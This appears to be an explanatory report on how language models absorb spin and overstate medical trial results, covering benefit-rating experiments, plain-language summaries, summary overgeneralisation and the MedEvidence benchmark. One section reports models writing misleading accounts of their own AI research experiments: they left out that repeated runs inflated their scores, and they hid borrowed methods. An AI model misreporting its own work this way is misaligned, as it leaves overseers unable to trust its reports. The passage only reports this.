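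Suppose a model gives 8 to treatments it favours and 2 to those it doubts. If spin raises its rating from 2 to 8 on a third of the trials, its average rating rises by 2 points. If a cautious clinician gives 5 or 3 instead and changes verdict just as often, the clinician's average rises by 0.67 points. The model would look three times as susceptible to spin, although both changed the same number of verdicts.

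One way to correct for this is to divide each shift by the standard deviation of the scores. The clinicians' interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so spin shifted their scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The models' shifts would need the same conversion to show how many times more susceptible to spin they are than the clinicians. Wide use of the scale probably does not explain the whole gap, because even the model that scores every trial either 2 or 8 would have to change its score on more than half of the trials to shift by 3.38 points.

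Clinicians with research experience are also a demanding group to compare models with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shift of 2.50 points is closer to the 1.7 to 2.3 points that Boutron and colleagues measured in patients and carers, although they read news stories instead of abstracts.

### Plain-language summaries

Patients are more likely to ask a chatbot what a study means than to ask it for a score out of 10. For the third task, the researchers used a prompt that began "My fifth grader asked me what this passage means" and requested a summary that a child of about ten could understand. All 22 models summarised both versions of every abstract, and the summaries averaged 208 tokens (roughly 150 words). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o Mini and OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model, then rated the treatments using only the summaries.

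The ratings were higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin, by 2.47 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, 3.59 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. The gap depended much more on which model judged the summaries than on which model wrote them.

Those three models' ratings had shifted by 2.50, 3.57 and 4.40 points when they rated the abstracts themselves. The shifts were almost the same for the summaries, which seem to have kept the spin at about its original strength. Yun and colleagues say it is unclear whether models amplify spin beyond the level in the source. Their measure could miss some exaggeration, because if a model made every treatment sound better, the scores for both versions would rise and the gap between them would not change. The judges were also susceptible to spin, and no human readers rated the summaries.

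The sample summaries show how models can carry spin over from an abstract. OpenBioLLM 70B summarised two versions of an abstract, one with spin and one neutral, about a trial of a treatment for patients with one to three brain tumours. In both summaries, it reported that the treatment did not help patients live longer or stay independent longer. But it ended its summary of the version with spin by saying that the treatment lowered the risk that the tumours would return, and its summary of the neutral version by saying that the treatment was no better than observation "for most outcomes". The summaries differ mostly in their endings, so a fact-checker who compared single sentences with the abstracts might find little wrong with either.

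Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B did worse with a trial in childhood leukaemia. In its summary of the version with spin, it wrote that the medicine "didn't really change how long the kids lived" and, a few sentences later, that using it "was a good thing for survival". It also described survival of "25% to 32% after 3 years" as "about the same for both groups". If those were the rates in the two groups, a 7-point difference would matter a great deal to parents, and calling the rates "about the same" would be a false equivalence unless the trial had ruled out a difference that large. The summary may therefore contain both kinds of error.

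### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the rating prompt. In the first, they told the model whether the abstract contained spin, using the correct label. In the second, they used the label the model itself had given in the detection task. In the third, they asked the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment in the same reply. All three prompts included an explanation of spin and an instruction to treat abstracts with spin more sceptically.

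The table gives the shift in benefit ratings for seven of the models and the average for all 22.

| Model | Original prompt | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
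| OpenBioLLM 8B | 2.74 | 2.83 | 3.30 | −0.11 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

Correct labels are useful for research, but patients have no expert to label each abstract. The model's own labels help less because some are wrong. Suppose a "spin" label lowers a model's rating by k points. With correct labels, only the version with spin loses those points, so the gap narrows by k. With the model's own labels, the neutral version sometimes loses them too. If a is the model's detection accuracy on equal numbers of both versions, the gap narrows by k × (2a − 1). Correct labels narrowed the average gap by 1.44 points. With an accuracy of 0.67, the models' own labels should have narrowed it by about 0.49 points (0.34 × 1.44), but they narrowed it somewhat more, by 0.79 points.

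Asking for detection and rating together worked best. It reduced the shift for every model, and brought it below the clinicians' 0.71 for five of them. Oddly, it worked better than supplying the correct labels, even though a model's own judgement can be wrong. Yun and colleagues also found that it worked for models that were poor at detecting spin, so better detection cannot be the whole explanation. The instruction to be sceptical may have pushed many scores towards the bottom of the scale, leaving less room for a gap. In the colposcopy example, GPT-4o Mini's rating fell from 7 to 4 for the version with spin and from 3 to 2 for the neutral version.

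A smaller gap is not always an improvement. AlpaCare 7B ended up rating treatments 1.29 points lower when the abstract had spin, and a model that gave every treatment the same score would have no gap. Because every trial in the set had a nonsignificant primary outcome, the experiment cannot show whether these prompts would make a model underrate a treatment that works. A patient could face that risk when asking about an effective drug whose trial report contains some spin.

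### A second set of 150 abstracts

Thirty cancer trials are a small and specialised sample, so the researchers also collected 150 abstracts in which human coders had already found spin, all from randomised trials in orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity. They had GPT-4o write the neutral versions, using the instructions the 2014 researchers had followed, and corrected only the formatting by hand.

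All the effects were smaller. Average detection accuracy fell to 0.60, and the best model, GPT-4o Mini, reached 0.77. Spin raised the benefit ratings by 1.99 points on average. The rating gaps for the plain-language summaries were 0.80 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, 1.69 with GPT-4o Mini and 1.70 with OpenBioLLM 70B.

Yun and colleagues attribute the smaller shifts to the neutral versions, which GPT-4o wrote. It may have left some of the spin in. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o was rewriting abstracts and could not restore omitted results, whereas the 2014 researchers added death rates to the breast cancer abstract. The two versions would then share more of their data, and more of the shift would come from wording, so 1.99 points may be closer than 3.38 to the effect of wording alone. No clinicians rated these abstracts, so there is no human figure to compare with the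 1.99.

Correct labels still helped, reducing the shift to 1.05 points. The models' own labels did not help. The shift was 2.00 points with them and 1.99 without. Under the formula above, labels with an accuracy of 0.60 would remove only a fifth of what correct labels removed, or about 0.19 points, so the expected benefit would have been hard to detect. Asking for detection and rating together reduced the shift, but by less than it had for the cancer trials. A patient asking about knee surgery should therefore expect less protection from such a prompt than the figure of 1.14 suggests.

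### Evidence on newer models

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested only small downloadable models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on the narrower task of deciding whether a reported outcome matched the trial's named primary outcome. A vote among three of the models was right 90% of the time, compared with about 79% for always answering "no".

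The closest evidence on more recent models comes from another study of cancer trials, *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026). Windisch asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether 250 trials had met their primary outcome. Given the title and abstract, the models were right 96 to 97% of the time. When Windisch edited the abstracts to reverse the stated result, the models' answers matched the edited text in 96 to 99% of cases.

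These models can therefore find the main result when an abstract states it, which a reader must do to see through spin. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell abstracts with spin from neutral ones almost perfectly, and spin still shifted its benefit ratings by 2.50 points. The newer models gave no benefit ratings in Windisch's study, so their high accuracy does not show that they would resist spin when a patient asks whether a treatment is worth taking.

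## Do models claim more than their source supports?

When a model writes a spun summary of a spun abstract, it repeats an overstatement already in its source. In the cancer trials, plain-language summaries kept the original spin at about the same strength. But a model could also overstate the result of a careful report.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's LLaMA. Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the models made broader claims than the texts they were summarising. They did not measure false differences between treatments, which are a separate problem from overly broad claims.

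### What counted as a broad claim

The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Some of them also summarised 100 full medical articles. Coders then read the conclusions of every original and every summary. They classed a text as broad if it contained at least one of the following:

- a generic, meaning a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events"
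- a result in the present tense, such as "the treatment is effective" where the original had "was effective"
- a recommendation, such as "doctors should offer the treatment"

Another researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and agreed closely with the other coders (kappa from 0.79 to 0.95). The coders compared the wording of each summary with that of the original, but did not judge whether the evidence justified a broad claim.

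### How often the models broadened a conclusion

Six of the models summarised the 100 medical abstracts with three prompts. The first only asked for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Twenty of the original abstracts had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of each set of 100 summaries had one.

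| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. These figures come from subtracting the 20 broad originals from each model's count of broad summaries, which reduces DeepSeek's count from 46 to 26 and LLaMA's from 93 to 73. Counting only the summaries that broadened a restricted original gives nearly the same range, 29 to 73%.

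Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the study, it multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90, with an interval from 1.11 to 3.26. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The prompt may also have produced longer summaries, which would be more likely to count as broad because one broad sentence was enough. If each sentence had a 5% chance of being broad, 23% of five-sentence summaries would count as broad, compared with 40% of ten-sentence ones.

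The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and most people who use a chatbot through its website cannot change it.

Three of the models summarised 100 articles that specialists had already summarised for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the specialists, with an interval from 3.06 to 7.70. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain one, which overstates the result because it treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of chances. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and when an outcome is common, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of chances. For example, with the simple prompt, 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the medical abstracts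 were broad, compared with 20% of the originals. The share is about three times as large, but the odds are more than seven times as high. Specialists who write for doctors are also a demanding comparison, and university press officers might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend using Claude because summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. As in clinical trials, though, the lack of a significant difference does not show equivalence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the regression results imply an odds ratio of 2.28, with an interval from about 0.95 to 5.45, so its summaries could have been no broader than the originals or much broader. ChatGPT-4.5 had almost the same odds ratio, 2.42, but Peters and Chin-Yee count it among the six models that overgeneralised. With the simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad summaries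 and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41. Neither model's result would be significant at the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers set for this analysis.

### Why a broad claim is not a false difference

Consider trial A from the first section, which compared a new antidepressant with an old one and showed equivalence. A model could summarise it in any of these ways:

| Summary of trial A | Broad claim? | False difference? |
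|---|---|---|
| "In this trial, response rates differed by 1 point, too little to matter." | No | No |
| "The two antidepressants work equally well." | Yes | No |
| "In this trial, the new antidepressant worked better." | No | Yes |
| "The new antidepressant works better." | Yes | Yes |

The coding scheme would penalise the second summary, even though it gives the right answer to a patient choosing between the drugs. It would pass the third, which says one drug is better when the trial did not find that. A model could therefore make broad claims often and never report a false difference, or make them rarely and still report false differences.

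The examples that Peters and Chin-Yee print include both a broadened finding of a difference and a broadened null result. One abstract reported that patients had significantly more blood clots after a hip or knee replacement if they took aspirin instead of enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clots. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin". The summary is in the present tense, but the trial did find that difference. Another abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and GPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. If the trial's confidence interval was wide, a reader who takes "significantly" to mean "by much" would wrongly conclude that the trial had shown equivalence.

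An example about surgery for severely blocked leg arteries comes closer to spin. According to the original study, the operation was safe and surgeons could perform it successfully in patients who had no other surgical option. DeepSeek wrote that the study had concluded the operation was "safe and effective" and offered "significant benefits". That is a stronger claim about the treatment itself, but the coders did not record such cases separately, so there is no reported rate for them.

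*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's publicity for the study, said that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. But the coders checked only whether conclusions were broader than the original, not whether they were inaccurate.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that some broadening is part of a summary's purpose. Abstracts in leading medical journals are unusually cautious, and scientists generalise much more freely in the discussion sections of their own papers. Peters and Chin-Yee answer that someone who asks for a summary of a text wants to know what that text reports. A patient who reads only the summary cannot tell which claims the model added. Still, Grawitch is right that the coding cannot distinguish a reasonable inference from an exaggeration, and that distinction matters more to a patient choosing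 a treatment than whether the claim appears in the source.

The results may also be out of date, since Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025. Turner (2026) reports in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, and most had weakened or disappeared within 15 months of publication. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, and one article is too few to show that newer models have stopped broadening conclusions.

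### How people and models read an unqualified statement

Broad wording matters more if readers take it to mean more than the scientist intended. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. Each person read some findings worded as generics, some in the past tense and some with a hedge such as "the study suggests that". They rated how widely each finding applied and how credible it was on five-point scales. The researchers also collected 50 sets of the same ratings from each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

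The table shows how each group's ratings of the generics differed from those of lay readers.

| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" may therefore expect patients to read the claim more narrowly than they will, and the two models rated such statements even more generously than patients would. The models were not necessarily wrong, since many trials have shown that statins reduce these events, and DeepSeek often cited related research to justify its ratings. The researchers did not measure what people or models already knew about each finding, so they cannot separate trust in the wording from knowledge of the subject.

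The study also asked people and models to choose the best way to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose a wording, 6% preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment" and 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time and DeepSeek 4% of the time. ChatGPT-5 often explained that hedging makes a result harder for non-experts to use.

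In the earlier study, Peters and Chin-Yee suggested that developers make models report results in the past tense. This may not be enough, because lay readers in the follow-up thought even past-tense findings applied much more widely than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did. None of the 18 findings was a null result or compared two treatments, so how patients read "the two drugs work equally well" remains unknown.

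### Summaries of 200 registered trials

A better test of whether models add their own overstatement would give them a trial's results without the authors' interpretation. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, came close to this with 200 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry (146 in cancer, 34 in mental health and 20 in type 2 diabetes). Each record included a brief description of the trial, its primary outcomes and its results, but no discussion or conclusion for a model to copy. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote separate summaries of every trial for doctors, patients and insurers, 1,800 in total. Williams prompted the models to use only the information in the record.

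One annotator scored 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness). Unsupported claims had the lowest average score (1.55), followed by factual accuracy (2.29), selective reporting (2.71) and the handling of statistics (2.73).

Williams gives no rate of unsupported claims, but the average score implies that between 45% and about 73% of the scored outputs got a 1, meaning they contained a clear violation, such as a claim that the record did not support. The share is 45% if all the other outputs got a 2, and about 73% if they all got a 3.

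A claim that goes beyond its source need not be about which treatment is better. Williams's example is a sentence about how a drug works, which could be true even though the record does not mention it. He did not count claims that one treatment was better than another. Reporting a false difference would probably also have lowered an output's score for selective reporting or statistics, and those scores were fairly high. By the same arithmetic, at least 71% of the outputs got full marks for selective reporting. Williams still takes the average selective reporting score of 2.71 to suggest that models tended to present results favourably, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a score so close to the maximum.

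The other 1,749 summaries add little evidence about unsupported claims. A smaller language model scored all 1,800 by estimating whether the trial record implied each sentence, but its scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). Williams also gave the models related research abstracts along with the record, which raised the automatic score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.0001). Like the result of trial D, this improvement is probably real but may be too small to matter. Given the near-zero correlation, it does not show whether the extra abstracts made unsupported claims less common.

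### Models that write up their own experiments

Models have also overstated their own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new method for training language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recently published one by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

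Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, much as measuring many outcomes in a trial makes a chance finding more likely. Both noted in their work records that the reruns would inflate their scores. In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. They described the new methods in detail but left out that the methods did little, were already known, or both. Such omissions are much closer to spin than a change of tense, and Fable 5's claim of an improvement is a false difference. But the models had been told to beat a baseline, which put them in the position of a trial author with a disappointing result. A model that summarises someone else's trial has no such target, so the test is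 weak evidence of how often it would do the same.

Two newer models, which had probably seen the published method in training, scored higher but also wrote misleading reports. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method but did not mention this. Claude Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score.

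## Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

A patient who asks which of two treatments is better usually needs an answer that draws on several trials, and the trials may disagree. Cochrane reviewers have already reconciled the trials on many such questions, so researchers can check a model's conclusions against theirs. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) checks models this way using MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) updated the paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, testing 25 models instead of 24 and adding a comparison with clinicians.

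The best model agreed with the reviewers on 62% of the questions. Models did best when the reviewers found one treatment better, and worst when the reviewers were uncertain. They tended to confuse an uncertain result with no difference.

### How the questions work

Three annotators turned statements from the reviews' abstracts into questions that all ask whether an outcome is "higher, lower, or the same" when one treatment is compared with another. The model received the studies the reviewers had used, as full text if it was free to reuse and as abstracts if not. It then chose one of five answers.

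| Answer | What the reviewers had concluded |
|---|---|
| Higher, or lower | There was a difference, stated firmly or with a qualifier such as "may reduce" |
| No difference | There was "no difference" or "no significant difference" |
| Uncertain effect | They analysed the data but were too uncertain to reach a conclusion |
| Insufficient data | No study had enough data to analyse |

The annotators kept a question only if at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis came from studies with usable numbers for both treatments. A careful reader should therefore have been able to get close to the reviewers' answer.

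*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi et al., 2026) later built on the benchmark. The paper's breakdown of the questions implies that the correct answer is "no difference" for 94, "lower" for 56 and "higher" for 53. The other 81 are uncertain or lack data. A model that always answered "no difference" would be right about a third of the time.

### How often models agreed with the reviewers

DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4% (interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. GPT-oss-120B, the model added in 2026, scored about 55%. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 250, so the scores seem to leave out 34 of the questions. Models trained to reason at length had no consistent advantage.

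Polzak and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to three clinicians, who spent about ten minutes on each and scored between 65% and 75%. The researchers conclude that the models lag behind experts, but the comparison is inconclusive because a score of 15 out of 20 has a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%, which includes the best model's score. The questions that every model got wrong are better evidence of a gap. There were 53 of them, so a random set of 20 should contain about four, yet at least one clinician answered each of the 20 correctly.

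On average, models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower". They did slightly worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly.

A confusion matrix shows which wrong answers a model gives in place of each correct one. Polzak and colleagues averaged the matrices of the models that scored at least 40%. The two main patterns they describe are that the models seldom answered "uncertain effect" and that they confused it with "no difference". Calling an uncertain result "no difference" is a false claim of equivalence. They did not single out answers of "higher" or "lower" where the correct answer was "no difference", although several of the answers they print contain this error.

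Some models may be more prone than others to report differences that the evidence doesn't support. Llama 3.3 70B beat all the other models on questions where the answer was "higher" or "lower", but it scored so poorly on "no difference" and "insufficient data" questions that its overall score was only 49%. A model that reported too many differences would show this pattern.

### Two questions that every model got wrong

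One question is whether surgical drains affect how often patients develop lymphocysts, pockets of fluid that can form after surgeons remove lymph nodes. In the first of two studies, patients with drains had more complications, a category that included lymphocysts (p = 0.01). But ultrasound found free abdominal fluid in 18% of them, compared with 36% of patients without drains (p = 0.03). The second study found no significant difference in lymphocysts (p = 0.2).

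The reviewers pooled the two studies and found no significant difference overall, so the benchmark's answer is "no difference". None of the 24 models gave that answer. DeepSeek V3 treated the free fluid as a stand-in for lymphocysts, classed the studies as conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". It did not try to pool the results, and doing so would have been difficult because the second study did not give the number of lymphocysts in both groups.

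The other question is which of two school policies led to more coronavirus infections confirmed by a PCR test, with or without symptoms. People at schools who had been in contact with an infected person either took a test every day and kept attending, or isolated for ten days.

The reviewers had one trial and considered it inconclusive. Data on staff tests came from only 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used daily testing, and the confidence interval was wide and consistent with no effect. The benchmark's correct answer is therefore "uncertain effect", which none of the 24 models gave.

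DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It cited a rate ratio of 0.96, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, but this was for infections with symptoms, a different outcome. Even for that outcome, the interval runs from a 25% lower rate with daily testing to a 22% higher one. The answer also cited the non-inferiority of daily testing, which does not show that the rates are the same, and did not mention the missing data.

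### Counting verdicts instead of combining data

In many of the printed answers, the model lists each study's conclusion and then follows the majority or the study it gives the most weight. This can lead to either kind of error.

GPT-4.1 wrongly reported equivalence when it compared two methods of managing fluids during surgery. In one trial, 15% of patients had major complications with the restrictive method and 5% with the alternative (p = 0.27). In another, the rates were 8% and 2% (p = 0.36), and in a third they were almost identical. GPT-4.1 noted that none of the differences was significant and answered "no difference". Altman and Bland described this mistake in 1995. A threefold difference in complications would matter a great deal to patients, and these trials could not rule it out. The reviewers called the effect uncertain, and only one of the 24 models gave the same answer.

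Counting how many trials found a significant difference can also hide a benefit that appears only when the trials are combined. In three trials, untrained bystanders gave CPR either with continuous chest compressions or with pauses for rescue breaths. None of the trials found a significant difference in survival, and a model answered "no difference". But when the reviewers pooled the trials, they found better survival with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

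Pooling can do this because it narrows the interval. Suppose the three trials had been the same size and each had found a ratio of 1.21. Each interval would have run from about 0.88 to 1.67, which includes 1. Pooling them divides the standard error (on a logarithmic scale) by √3, which gives the reviewers' interval of 1.01 to 1.46.

DeepSeek V3 reported a false difference from a trial of methylphenidate, a stimulant, for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly in patients who took the drug and nonsignificantly in those who took a placebo, and the model answered that fatigue was lower with the drug. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups with each other and found no difference, an answer that no model gave. Reporting the change within one group is a common form of spin in trial reports, and the model repeated it as a finding.

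Models also based answers on studies that the reviewers considered too small. DeepSeek R1 answered that doxepin, a drug given to Parkinson's patients for insomnia, reduced their fatigue (p = 0.02), but the reviewers had judged the study's 12 patients too few to support any conclusion. Polzak and colleagues suggest that the style of scientific papers may too easily influence models' answers.

DeepSeek V3 did better with a study of 87 premature babies that compared two ways of monitoring feeding. Two babies in one group developed a serious bowel disease, and none in the other did. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to point out that the study was small and the disease rare, and answer "uncertain effect". It could therefore apply the right reasoning without a special prompt, but did not do so reliably.

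### Certainty and agreement between studies

Models agreed with the reviewers more often when the certainty of the evidence was higher, and also when more of the individual studies supported the reviewers' conclusion. DeepSeek V3 matched the review's conclusion on 92% of questions where every study agreed with it and 41% where none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models accept what studies report even when experts would doubt it.

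The examples support that reading, but the type of answer could also explain both trends. Questions with the answer "uncertain effect" mostly involve evidence of very low certainty. Trial reports rarely conclude that their result is uncertain, so few individual studies will agree with such a review. If models simply avoid the answer "uncertain effect", their scores will be lower where certainty and agreement are lower.

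The measure of agreement is also partly circular. The researchers counted a study as agreeing with the review if DeepSeek V3, given only that study, chose the correct answer. When a question has only one study, agreement therefore means little more than that DeepSeek V3 answers the question correctly. This exaggerates the link between agreement and DeepSeek V3's accuracy, and perhaps the accuracy of other models that make similar mistakes. Two clinicians who each judged 50 questions from a single study agreed with DeepSeek V3's verdicts 74% of the time.

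*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) concludes that the strength of evidence can be read from a model's internal activity but not from the grades the model states. This does not settle whether models distinguish a null result from an inconclusive one, because the researchers labelled null results "uncertain". They trained their method to recognise true claims by pairing each reported difference with its opposite, and a null result has no clear opposite.

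### Medical fine-tuning and expert prompts

Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower set of material. None of the medically fine-tuned models in MedEvidence did better than the general model it came from, and most did worse. Long documents seem to have caused much of the decline, judging by the table.

| Model | Medical? | Input limit (tokens) | Score, abstracts only | Score, full text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
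| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 131,000 | 60% | 38% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | Yes | 16,000 | 60% | 3% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | No | 8,000 | 58% | 0% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Yes | 8,000 | 53% | 0% |

When the models read only abstracts, the medical models did about as well as the general ones. With full articles, every model with a low input limit failed almost completely, including the general-purpose Llama 3.0. These models had to read long articles in pieces and revise their answer after each piece, and many of their final answers were not in the required format. The results therefore give no reason to prefer a medical model, but they do not show that medical training makes a model worse at interpreting a trial.

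Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to act as the author of a Cochrane review. For each study, the model had to describe the design and the patients, grade the evidence using a table, summarise the findings and suggest an answer. It then answered the question from these summaries. The prompt raised accuracy for the five models that had done worst with the basic prompt but lowered it for several of the best, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. Accuracy was still lower when the evidence was less certain.

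The prompt may have encouraged the model to count verdicts instead of combining the studies' results. It requires an answer from each study, and its table ranks types of study but doesn't explain how to combine results. The summaries may also have left out numbers that the model needed later.

Worked examples also had mixed effects. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 45% to 63% with three examples. However, fewer than 60% of its original answers had followed the required format, so it may mainly have learned the format. DeepSeek V3 scored 5 to 7 points lower with examples than without.

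### Some of the "correct" answers may be wrong

The annotators chose "no difference" whenever reviewers reported "no significant difference". They did not check whether the confidence interval excluded a difference large enough to matter. Some answers that the benchmark counts as correct may therefore be false equivalences, and a model that correctly answers "uncertain effect" to such a question is marked wrong.

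This may have happened with a question about preventing strokes in people with a small hole between two chambers of the heart. Three trials compared closing the hole with drug treatment, and none had a significant main result (p = 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08). In the third, closure did significantly better in two further analyses that took account of the treatment patients actually received. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", but the benchmark's answer is "no difference".

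Polzak and colleagues say that the model overthought the question, since reviewers normally compare patients by the treatment the trial assigned them. They are right that the further analyses deserve less weight. But the three main results do not show equivalence either, and a p-value of 0.08 is compatible with a substantial benefit, so the model's answer is at least defensible.

The same doubt applies to the question about drains. The drainage and coronavirus reviews both reported nonsignificant results, but the drainage reviewers wrote that there was no significant difference, while the coronavirus reviewers wrote that the effect was uncertain. If reviewers describe similar evidence in different ways, some of the models' apparent confusion between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" comes from inconsistent wording in the reviews used to grade them. This does not justify the models' answers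 on coronavirus testing or surgical fluids, where the reviewers gave specific reasons for their doubts.

The answer key may also contain false differences. It lists "X may reduce Y" as "lower" and "X may increase Y" as "higher", but the GRADE template allows this wording for inconclusive results, as in its quality-of-life example. A model that labelled such a result inconclusive would be marked wrong.

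Formatting also affects the scores. DeepSeek V3 correctly answered "lower" to a question about newborn deaths but lost the mark because it put the word in bold. Eight of the models gave a valid answer less than 60% of the time. Bad formatting is not the main problem, though, because on average only 58% of the valid answers were correct.

### When the evidence contradicts what a model knows

A model might report a false difference because it learned in training that one treatment is better and gives that more weight than the trials. However, Mo and colleagues found that models rarely contradict the evidence they are given, even when it is absurd.

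They started with the 203 MedEvidence questions whose answer was "higher", "lower" or "no difference". In each question and its studies, they replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Everything else stayed the same, so a model might read an otherwise realistic trial report in which the treatment was a toaster or heroin. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the 809 altered questions.

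Without the studies, models answered "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the studies, their answers barely differed between treatments. Telling a model to answer as an experienced clinician made no difference. Telling it to be sceptical helped a little, but replacing the real treatment still raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. When the treatment was toxic, the reasoning in up to 80% of responses showed no sign that anything was wrong. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a benchmark of 81 meta-analyses, where every model tested accepted false evidence and built a coherent conclusion on it.

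Models are often right to follow the text they are given. A reader who meets the made-up word "blirbex" in a trial report can reasonably assume that it is a drug, and the model is asked what the studies found. Mo and colleagues do not argue that models should reject all surprising evidence. Following the text can help or mislead a patient. A model that would otherwise rate a new drug as better should still report a null result if the trial report states it clearly, but if the report has spin, the model is likely to follow that too.

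The experiment suggests that prior belief is not the main cause of the errors on MedEvidence, where the models were also given the studies. It is weaker evidence about the more ordinary case where a model has often read that one drug is better but the trials show that the two are equivalent. A toaster in a drug trial is obviously a mistake or a code name, so a model may handle it differently from a claim it has reason to believe.

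There was also weak evidence that one model preferred to report differences. After it was given the studies but before it had written anything, the small model OLMo-3-7B-Think gave its highest probability to the answer "higher", which was correct for only 26% of the questions. It may have favoured "higher" only because that was the first option listed.

### Newer models and open web searches

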